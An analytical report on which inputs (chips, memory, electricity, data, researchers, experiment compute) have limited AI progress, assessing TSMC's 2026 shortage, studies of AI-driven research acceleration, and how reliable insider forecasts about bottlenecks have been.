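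Wei had checked whether cloud companies could pay. He said they had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and that they were "very rich". But the cloud companies sell much of their computing power to AI laboratories, which depend on investors, and some of those investors also sell chips. Chip orders are weaker evidence of real demand when the seller has helped to pay for them. In July an analyst pointed out that TSMC's direct customers were putting money into AI companies, and Wei said TSMC had no plans to do the same.

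Investors began to doubt the spending in the autumn. Chip company shares fell sharply in Asia on the day of TSMC's October call. According to 박, investors worried about proposals to slow AI development, whether AI companies could raise enough money, and rising interest rates. On November 5 the Nasdaq index of American shares dropped 5.5%, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists similar worries about financing and returns, and adds that the Democrats' midterm victory might slow data center construction.

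Chip factories were as full on November 6 as on November 4, despite the fall in share prices. The fall will affect supply only if AI companies find it harder to raise money and cancel orders. There was no sign of that in October, when TSMC kept its capital budget at $60–64 billion and reported that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for its customers' finances and power supplies. No comparable evidence has come out since the November falls. TSMC's capital budget for 2027 will be an early test. In October Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张, so a figure near $60 billion would suggest that money had become a constraint.

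### The verdict on the three tests

Chips and memory were scarce in 2026, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any earlier claim that an input was scarce. Rents for old GPUs rose, memory makers earned unusually high margins, and TSMC sold more than it had planned and still turned customers away. Wei was right in January that silicon limited the industry as a whole more than electricity did, but he was less precise about which part of TSMC was the bottleneck.

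Most of the forecasts can't be judged yet, but many of them have dates.

| Forecast | Made by | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, starts volume production | Wei, April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| The second Arizona factory starts volume production | Wei, October 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Annual capacity for the 2-nanometer family more than doubles | Wei, October 2026 | End of 2027 |
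| TSMC's supply is tighter than in 2026 | TSMC, October 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Another 3-nanometer factory opens in Tainan | Wei, October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| The second factory in Japan starts volume production | Wei, April 2026 | End of 2028 |
| The memory shortage eases, but not before this date | Tan, February 2026 | 2028 |
| The gap between demand and TSMC's supply narrows | Wei, January 2026 | 2028–2029 |
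| Chip-printing machines set the ceiling | Dylan Patel, March 2026 | 2030 |

TSMC will probably meet the factory dates. In October all its projects were on schedule, and it had brought Arizona forward slightly. The dates are forecasts about its own construction, so they deserve more trust than its forecast that the gap will narrow, which also depends on demand. Its one dated forecast for 2026, close to 30% revenue growth, was far too low, as was its 2023 forecast for AI chips.

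The shortage has not visibly slowed AI so far. The computing power sold each quarter kept growing at its earlier rate through the middle of 2026, and Anthropic's sales surged while GPUs were sold out. Phone and PC makers, which had to pay more for memory, bore more of the cost than AI companies did. A harder test will come in 2027, when TSMC will have used up many of the quick ways to increase output from its existing factories and most of its new factories will still be under construction.

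## 2025–2026: people or computing power inside the laboratories

AI systems now do a large part of the work of building their successors, which has changed the old question of whether people or computing power limits AI. Building a leading model takes engineering (writing code, setting up hardware and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the next idea), according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As AI takes over more of this work, progress might be limited by the remaining human staff's time, by computing power for experiments, or by judgment about what is worth trying, which researchers call taste.

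Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: six to write the code, three to run the experiments, and one to decide what to try and what the results mean. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 weeks, so research goes about twice as fast. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes four weeks, and only more chips or quicker decisions would shorten it further.

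Forecasts of very fast progress depend heavily on whether people or computing power limits research. An AI that could do all of a researcher's thinking might find better training methods. Those methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which would find the next improvement sooner. People who study this loop call its strongest form a software intelligence explosion, because it would need no new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* presents it as plausible, partly because better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments need. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress from two inputs, thinking and computing power for experiments. Thinking grows as the software improves, while computing power stays fixed, so the outcome depends on how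 well extra thinking can make up for limited experiments.

A limit of this kind can still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a common version of the two-input formula, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but at that pace a laboratory would make a year's progress in 12 days. In the earlier two-input example, where the elasticity was 0.5, the ceiling was a doubling.

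### What companies paid for researchers in 2025

In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, according to The Verge. News reports over the next weeks described even larger packages:

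- Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's work on AI models, for more than $200 million over several years.
- The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million.
- The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description.

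The cost of computing helps explain these sums. Deitke's package comes to about $62 million a year, while Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025. A researcher who made that investment 0.1% more productive would have been worth the salary. Mark Zuckerberg also promised that his new laboratory would have more computing power per researcher than any other, so he evidently thought the people he wanted to hire cared about chips as well as money.

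The bidding is strong evidence that a few researchers were scarce, but weak evidence that a lack of people held the laboratories back more than a lack of chips did. A company with more chips gains more from someone who uses them well, so the pay of star researchers would rise as companies bought chips, even if chips were the tighter limit.

### What researchers said in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that can do AI research. They had invited 182. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, soon after those offers. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from smaller or less specialized firms and from nonprofits.

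Possible constraints came up in 16 interviews, computing power in 11 and data in 5. Field and colleagues give no count for human time, but quote a researcher at a leading company who called it "one massive binding constraint". The researcher expected the constraint to disappear once models could reliably evaluate their own answers.

The counts don't show which constraint mattered most. The interviewers asked what might stand in the way of automated research, not what was slowing the participants' own projects. Some of the 11 saw computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve. Participants were not a random sample, and a single author sorted their answers into categories. CSET's 2022 survey, in which American researchers ranked people as the top constraint, asked different questions of a mostly academic group, so the two results don't show that opinion had changed.

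Field and colleagues also report a more practical sign that computing power was scarce. In ten interviews, researchers said that companies might keep their best research models to themselves, because chips used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would otherwise take $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that were true of all research work, no company would have paid $250 million to hire one person. Companies apparently expected star researchers to do something that AI could not yet do.

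### Why two measurements gave opposite answers

Company data could in principle show whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu collected figures from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

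Their first estimate, an elasticity of 2.58, implies that a laboratory would use about six times as much computing per employee if wages doubled relative to computing prices. Their second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would imply no change.

The estimates measure computing in different units. Whitfill and Wu first counted calculations, which became much cheaper while wages rose. Laboratories shifted their spending toward computing, as a company does when it can replace an expensive input with a cheap one.

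They then counted experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest model. Models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Laboratories still shifted their spending toward experiments. A company that spends a growing share of its money on an input that is becoming more expensive probably can't do without it. The same shift in spending supports either conclusion, depending on whether researchers need calculations or large experiments. Better algorithms don't solve the problem of needing large experiments, because they make the experiment and the full-size model cheaper by the same proportion.

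The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run is therefore constant in their data, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. Also, once they control for training compute, almost all the remaining variation that prices could explain is in the number of employees. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90% share for experiments at OpenAI in 2024, which is far from the one-to-three ratio Whitfill and Wu used.

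### Two estimates of whether the loop can sustain itself

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated how much software improves when research effort doubles. The return is 1 if software efficiency also doubles. When AI systems do the research, a return above 1 means each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and a return below 1 means the improvements gradually slow down.

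They first measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty ranges extended below it. Papers are also a rough measure, since language models borrowed ideas from computer vision that a count of language papers would miss.

A second estimate is based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold, its staff 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of AI software about threefold. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, the estimated return is just under 1.

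That figure describes a period when OpenAI was adding both people and computing. If AI supplied unlimited researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, only the one-third of research effort that comes from people would grow. The return would fall to about 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers would improve software by only about 25%. The same correction lowers the estimates from published papers to below 1.

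The correction assumes that the elasticity of substitution between people and computing is exactly 1. The penalty is smaller if they replace each other more easily than that, and the loop stops sooner if they replace each other less easily. Ho and Whitfill's answer therefore depends on an elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided estimating that number by asking how much a more capable model raises research productivity, whatever the reason. By their calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, so to meet that threshold it would have had to make the company's research at least 15% more productive than the older model did.

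The estimate of the actual gain came from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which was less than the loop required.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, which an average would hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, it would have been about 17% a point, above the threshold.

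| Study | Evidence | Result | Could AI researchers speed up progress without more chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, counting calculations | Spending and staff at four laboratories | Elasticity of 2.58 | Yes, by replacing computing |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting large experiments | The same | Elasticity of about zero | Hardly at all |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's growth, 2022–2025 | Return of about 0.3 with chips fixed | For a while, then the gains fade |
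| Cunningham and colleagues | Capability scores and a staff survey | About 9% a point, with 15% needed | Not enough to sustain itself so far |

The three studies agree on how uncertain the answer is, but they are not three independent opinions, because Parker Whitfill is an author of all three and Cheryl Wu of two. Other models leave the problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that computing power for experiments could limit progress, but covers only the conditions under which AI thinking can replace human thinking.

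### How much AI has already sped up one laboratory

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the closest outside look so far at whether this acceleration has begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

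The estimate is rough. The speedup ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it dropped to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

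Anthropic made a similar claim in the filing for its stock market listing, where it said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A company about to sell shares may benefit from describing its research as accelerating, though crossing this threshold also invites regulation.

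The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. A doubling gives about that figure if AI accounts for 80% of it in proportional terms, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They then brought their forecasts forward sharply, and all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather give up its entire human research staff than do without it.

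Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but Anthropic also uses computing for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company good reason to buy more computing.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI raises the effective amount of research labor fourfold while computing for experiments stays the same, progress speeds up about 2.1-fold. If the laboratory also quadruples that computing, progress speeds up fourfold. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra computing lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than 50%.

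This objection matters more for forecasting than for explaining the past. The extra chips may have been worth buying only because AI had made researchers more productive, in which case AI is partly responsible for them too. But Anthropic still had to obtain the chips. If Tadepalli is right, a laboratory that could no longer expand its computing would speed up much less than METR's figure suggests.

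### Whether judgment is the next limit

In 15 of the 25 interviews, researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was in checking ideas, since AI can produce many but must still tell the good from the bad. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the valuable ones. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical.

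Two tests from 2026 support different conclusions. In one, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its own models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. It reported that its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

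The gap between models and experts on TASTE is probably real, but the test is too small to rank the models. A 60% score is about 55 pairs out of 92, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about once in 25 attempts. So the November results don't show that models are getting worse at this, though they suggest that large gains in other abilities have not brought an equally large gain here. Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

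Research taste is a weak point in the AI Futures Project's forecast. One of its simpler methods extends the recent trend in models' research taste and gives a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When Lifland and colleagues restricted the full model to scenarios matching METR's speedup, its median date was February 2027. In the typical scenario, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The TASTE results are hard to reconcile with that assumption, at least for safety research, but Anthropic's 64% figure supports it.

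### What a six-week delay would cost

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

The delay applied to one large training run, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. During the six weeks, its researchers, AI agents and experiments could keep producing better methods for the eventual run. If the estimate is right, the starting date of a single large run is far from the binding constraint. But the estimate is a modeling result from a group that had to revise its forecasts drastically only weeks before. A delay that also stopped experiments would be a much more direct test of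 how important computing power is.

### The verdict on the three tests

Star researchers were scarce in 2025, as their high pay shows. Computing power for experiments was probably scarce too, since researchers described companies having to choose between serving customers and doing research. Chip prices can't confirm this, because they reflect demand for all uses. Judgment isn't sold separately, but companies were partly paying for it when they hired star researchers.

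The insiders who named human time, computing power or judgment as the limit gave no dates, so only the independent analysts' forecasts can be tested. If METR's estimate is right, the AI Futures Project's August forecast was too slow. The project's new forecast can be checked at the end of 2027.

No shortage of people or computing power visibly slowed AI research. METR estimated that research sped up at Anthropic, which counts against any claim that either shortage had already stopped the pace from rising. But leading laboratories have been adding staff, AI agents and chips at the same time, so their record can't show what would happen if one of the three stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill suggested giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to find out. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking laboratories for a similar experiment, or at least a survey asking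 managers how much faster they thought they could go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

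## How reliable the claims have been, and how a forecaster can use them

Insiders have usually been right about which input was short but much less reliable about what would happen next. The table compares eleven of their claims with four forecasts by independent analysts. For brevity, it omits several other claims, including OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which reported no shortage, and Altman's January 2024 remark that AI needed an energy breakthrough.

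| Date | Speaker | Input named | Dated forecast | Scarce when named? | Forecast true? | Did the limited activity slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insiders** | | | | | | |
| 2016 | Ng, Baidu | Data and skilled people | None | Yes, for people | – | Unclear |
| 2018 | Gagné, Element AI | Skilled people | Shortage lasts at least 3–4 years | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 2018 | Lee, Sinovation Ventures | Private data | China level with the US by 2023 | Unclear | No | No |
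| May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | GPUs | Several products in 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for some months |
| Sept. 2023 | Liu, TSMC | Packaging | Shortage eases by early 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, for some months |
| Feb. 2024 | Musk, xAI | Transformers, then electricity | Too little electricity for the chips in 2025 | Partly | No | No |
| April 2024 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Power plants, lines and permits | No one-gigawatt data center in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Some sites only |
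| Dec. 2024 | Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Training text | None | Partly | – | Pretraining, probably |
| Nov. 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | Buildings with power | None | Yes | – | Some sites only |
| Jan. 2026 | Musk, xAI | Power generation | Unpowered chips, maybe by the end of 2026 | Partly | Open | No |
| Jan. 2026 | Wei, TSMC | TSMC's chips | Gap narrows in 2028–2029 | Yes | Not due | No |
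| **Independent analysts** | | | | | | |
| Jan. 2022 | Lohn and Musser | Money for computing | Growth trend breaks by about 2024 | No | Yes | Training growth only |
| Nov. 2022 | Epoch AI | Training text | High-quality text runs out around mid-2024 | No | No | No |
| Aug. 2023 | Pascal | GPUs | Shortage lasts through 2023, perhaps into 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some months |
| Aug. 2024 | Epoch AI | Electricity, then chips | A run of 2×10²⁹ calculations is possible by 2030 | Partly | Not due | No |

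### What the counts can support

In seven of the eleven insider claims, the input was clearly in short supply when the speaker named it. In three others, only part of it was. In 2024, for example, curated text was scarce but filtered web text was not. The remaining claim, Lee's, can't be scored because private data has no market price. However, this test is easy to pass.

Eight of the insiders gave a date, and six of those dates have passed. Three of the six forecasts came true and three failed. Liu's failed, but it would have been right if he had meant the rental market for H100s. Altman's came true, but a strict judge could fail it because fine-tuning for GPT-4 was late. Depending on how these two are judged, the insiders got between two and four of the six right.

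The successful forecasts were also easier to make. Gagné expected a shortage to continue, Zuckerberg expected nobody to finish a very large construction project within 20 months, and Altman was mostly describing OpenAI's own plans. The three that failed depended on things the speaker could not see or control. Liu had to guess how many chips TSMC's customers would order, and Musk how fast the world would build chips and power supplies.

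Of the four independent forecasts, three have come due and two of those were right. The numbers are far too small to compare this record with three out of six. Even if the claims were a random sample, which they aren't, three successes out of six would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 88%, and two out of three with anything from 9% to 99%.

The independent analysts did not clearly know more than industry insiders. Pascal had no product to sell, but his forecast drew on what cloud executives had told him. Lohn and Musser were right about a trend that had largely broken already. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast was wrong, and the outcome fell outside its 90% interval. But Epoch AI had published its assumptions and explained two years later which of them had been wrong, so anyone using the forecast could see what to change. That is rarely possible with a remark on an earnings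 call.

None of the eleven insider claims preceded a visible slowdown in AI progress as a whole (last column), though the 2023 GPU shortage delayed services, and other shortages delayed construction sites and probably reduced the gains from pretraining. Several claims concern the same shortage, so a fairer count is about five separate shortages: skilled people, data, GPUs in 2023, electricity, and chips in 2026. Zero slowdowns in five cases is still consistent with a true rate as high as 45%. The record is a reason to doubt that the next shortage will slow AI progress, but it doesn't come close to ruling it out.

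The table also includes only inputs that someone named as a constraint, so recounting it can't show how much a claim should change a forecast. That would also require cases in which an input did slow AI, to see whether insiders had warned about it, and there has been no clear case of such a slowdown since 2015.

### The argument for ignoring industry leaders

In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to industry leaders about the future of AI. They were reacting to a sudden change of opinion. For most of that year, the industry had expected larger models to keep bringing better results. Then news organizations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and many insiders began saying that gains would come from letting models compute for longer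 before answering. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor found very little new information behind the change, and they also warned against declaring the older approach dead.

Narayanan and colleagues accepted that insiders know some things first, such as how an unreleased model performs. But they put this lead at a few months at most, because several companies were close to the frontier and some published their models. A lead that short matters little in a three-year forecast. They also argued that technical skill doesn't help much, because most AI forecasts simply extend a trend, and how far companies scale up depends largely on whether it makes business sense. Industry leaders had also been too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade.

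The estimate of a few months is more convincing for claims about what models can do than for claims about inputs. TSMC's managers know roughly how much they can produce in 2027 from the factories already under construction, and a company that has ordered a transformer knows the promised delivery date. Insiders have no such advantage in forecasting demand.

The essay also called the leaders' predictions "conveniently vague". Three of the eleven insider claims in the table had no date. The undated share of all insider claims is probably higher, because dated claims are easier to check and so more likely to be included in a table like this one.

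The essay's main example of self-interest was Sutskever. At OpenAI, which needed money for larger models, he had a reason to promote scaling. Safe Superintelligence had much less money than its rivals, so there he had a reason to persuade investors that size no longer decided who would win, and he began talking about data running out. He still held that view in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

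The timing is consistent with his interests shaping his beliefs, but also with other explanations. OpenAI's unreleased Orion model had reportedly fallen short of expectations in internal tests, according to TIME's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?*, so a believer in scaling had some new evidence to consider. His beliefs could also have shaped his interests, since a researcher who comes to think that ideas matter more than size has a good reason to leave a large company and start a small one. We can't tell which explanation is right from one man's career.

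### Whether interests predict the input

If interests explained the claims, knowing what a speaker sells, buys or lobbies for should help to predict which input the speaker will name.

| Interest in the input named | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Sold the input, or a remedy for the shortage | Gagné, Liu, Wei, Musk in 2026 |
| Held a lot of it, or invested in companies that used it | Ng, Lee |
| Needed to buy or build it | Altman, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Musk in 2024 |
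| Competed with companies richer in another input | Sutskever |

All eleven claims fit somewhere in this table, which is a problem for the theory. Wei named TSMC's own product as the constraint and Nadella named something Microsoft lacked, but a critic can find a motive for both. TSMC could charge more during a shortage, and Nadella could reassure investors that customers were waiting. Because the theory explains a seller's claim and a buyer's claim equally well, it does not predict which input either will name.

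Following one speaker over time is more informative. Musk was building an AI company throughout, but he complained about GPUs in 2023 and about voltage transformers and electricity in February 2024. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that he said in April that the chip bottleneck was easing. TSMC sold both processors and packaging for the whole period. It blamed packaging in 2023, when it had processor capacity to spare, and wafers in January 2026, when it didn't. In both cases the claim changed when supply changed, while the speaker's interests stayed about the same. A speaker's position in the supply chain seems to be a better guide than their interests, because buyers name what they are waiting for and suppliers name what their customers are waiting for from them.

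A speaker's interests may have more influence on the remedy they recommend. Musk recommended solar power and Altman an energy breakthrough such as fusion, and each had a business interest in his remedy. Both were right that AI would need much more electricity, but companies that could not get it from the grid have mostly turned to gas. Gagné is a counterexample, since he wanted university courses that would have made it easier for customers to do without Element AI.

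A speaker's interests may also affect the dates they predict. Morris noted that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is selling. Musk had planned for SpaceX to reach Mars by 2024, and the Cybertruck came out more than two years late. In the same April 2024 interview, he predicted AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, while xAI was trying to raise billions of dollars. A forecaster can correct for this habit fairly easily by keeping the direction of the forecast and moving the date back.

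### How honest experts get limits wrong

Chip engineers made a similar kind of mistake for years without any obvious motive. As Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, showed, experts had been predicting since 1977 that optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, was about to reach its physical limit. They based this on a standard formula:

smallest printable feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

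The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In the late 1970s, experts took k to be 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167, and the shortest usable wavelength to be 0.24 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). With those values, the formula gave a limit of 1.44 micrometers.

The formula was right, but the numbers the experts put into it changed. They had ruled out larger lenses partly because these have a smaller depth of focus, and chipmakers then wanted a depth three times the size of the smallest feature. Chipmakers later learned to work with a depth about equal to the feature size. Nikon and Canon built much better lenses, which made apertures of up to 0.5 usable, and better coatings and process control lowered k to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings. With the aperture and k both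 at 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 micrometers, a sixth of the supposed limit.

Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and concluded that they had wrongly treated the current performance of lenses, coatings and customers as a fixed limit. Acting on this mistake, IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, one of the intended replacements for optical lithography. Nearly 20 years after Henderson's paper, chipmakers were still using optical lithography, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*.

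Epoch AI made much the same mistake in 2022 when it assumed that developers could use only the kind of text they were already using. Musk also made it when he treated turbine blades as the limit on gas power, but buyers turned to engines. Specialists may be especially prone to this mistake because they know the current method so well.

The opposite mistake is to assume that every limit will be overcome soon enough not to matter. *But won't we run out of data*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about superhuman AI, points out that people learn from far less data than AI systems and run on about 100 watts. That is a good argument that neither data nor electricity permanently limits intelligence. But it doesn't show how long engineers will need to match the brain's efficiency, and a forecaster usually has to predict the next few years.

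### What insiders can see

One reply to Narayanan and colleagues is that insiders see order books, delivery dates and stocks of parts that outsiders don't. Research on company forecasts suggests that this helps mainly with questions about the company itself. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of their companies' annual earnings with those of outside analysts. Managers did better when the result depended on matters inside the company, such as unusually large inventories or spare capacity, while analysts did better when the company's fortunes moved with the wider economy, including energy costs. The two groups did about equally well on industry-wide matters.

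This matches the record in AI fairly well. Nadella's claim that Microsoft could not plug in all its chips was about his own company's inventory, so he deserved more trust on that question than almost anyone else. Musk's forecast of an industry-wide electricity shortage fell outside the area where managers have an advantage. Liu made both kinds of claim in one statement, and he was right about his packaging lines but wrong about demand.

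A second reply is that insiders stake their own money. *Equity ownership in IPO issuers by brokerage firms and affiliated research coverage* gives this some support from the stock market. It finds that when brokerage firms own shares in the companies their analysts cover, the analysts' recommendations are less overoptimistic and share prices react to them more strongly. But spending money on a forecast shows only that the forecaster believes it. TSMC backed its forecasts with tens of billions of dollars a year and still built too little capacity for 2026.

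### What conflicts of interest did to financial analysts

Researchers have studied conflicts of interest much more thoroughly on Wall Street than in AI. An investment bank earns fees from selling a company's new shares, while its analysts advise investors on whether to buy them. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) covers 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shortly after the offering, analysts at the lead bank issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. Investors discounted the lead bank's advice, with share prices rising 2.7% on its recommendations and 4.4% on the others. They did not discount it enough, because over two years the shares the lead bank recommended did worse than those other firms recommended by more than 50 percentage points.

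Later studies were less damning. *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions* (Mehran and Stulz, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found no consensus that these conflicts had systematically harmed customers. One study that repeated Michaely and Womack's method on 1994–2001 data found that investors discounted the conflicted advice and that following it did not cost them more than following unconflicted advice. The review also raised the possibility that companies choose banks whose analysts already like them. Sutskever may likewise have formed his opinion before he founded his company.

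The effect of conflicts of interest depended on the forecast's time horizon. In *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, Agrawal and Chen (2012) examined more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings and 38,000 forecasts of long-term growth, and measured conflicts by the share of each firm's revenue that came from the businesses creating them. Conflicts had no detectable effect on the accuracy or bias of the quarterly forecasts, but analysts at firms that relied more on trading commissions made more optimistic long-term forecasts. Agrawal and Chen explain that a wrong quarterly forecast quickly embarrasses its author, while errors in a forecast of growth over several years are much harder to identify. A claim that chips will be short next quarter therefore deserves more trust than a claim by the same person about 2030, even before allowing for the greater difficulty of predicting 2030.

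Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Independent Analysts' Estimates of Firm Value* cites earlier research that found independent analysts forecast earnings less accurately than analysts at investment banks. Banks can pay for better analysts and more research. But Mehran and Stulz cite a study in which investors would have earned almost 8 percentage points more a year, before trading costs, by following independent analysts' "buy" recommendations rather than the banks'. A forecaster who wants the best information and the least bias may have to take the facts from an insider and the conclusion from someone else.

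In *Conflict or Credibility*, Spindler defends the conflicted analysts, arguing that their research could credibly pass on good news that companies found too legally risky to publish themselves. If the same is true in AI, an executive's remark at a conference may include information that the company's lawyers would keep out of a formal filing.

### How far off expert forecasts are

Insiders can mislead even when their forecasts are unbiased. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 14,800 forecasts that chief financial officers made of the American stock market's return over the next year. The forecasts were right on average, but the ranges the executives gave were far too narrow. In an earlier study, *Managerial Miscalibration* by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual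 return, but the return fell inside only 36% of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own companies.

If the errors followed a bell curve centered on the forecast, the executives' ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the result 80% of the time. The same correction would turn an executive's 80% range of 12 to 24 months for the end of a shortage into about 2 to 34 months. The factor comes from forecasts of stock returns, so it is only a rough guide for chip shortages, but Liu's single estimate of 18 months would have been more useful with a wide range around it.

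Forecasts of AI itself tend to underestimate progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records), to forecast long-term risks and some near-term developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both beat educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters.

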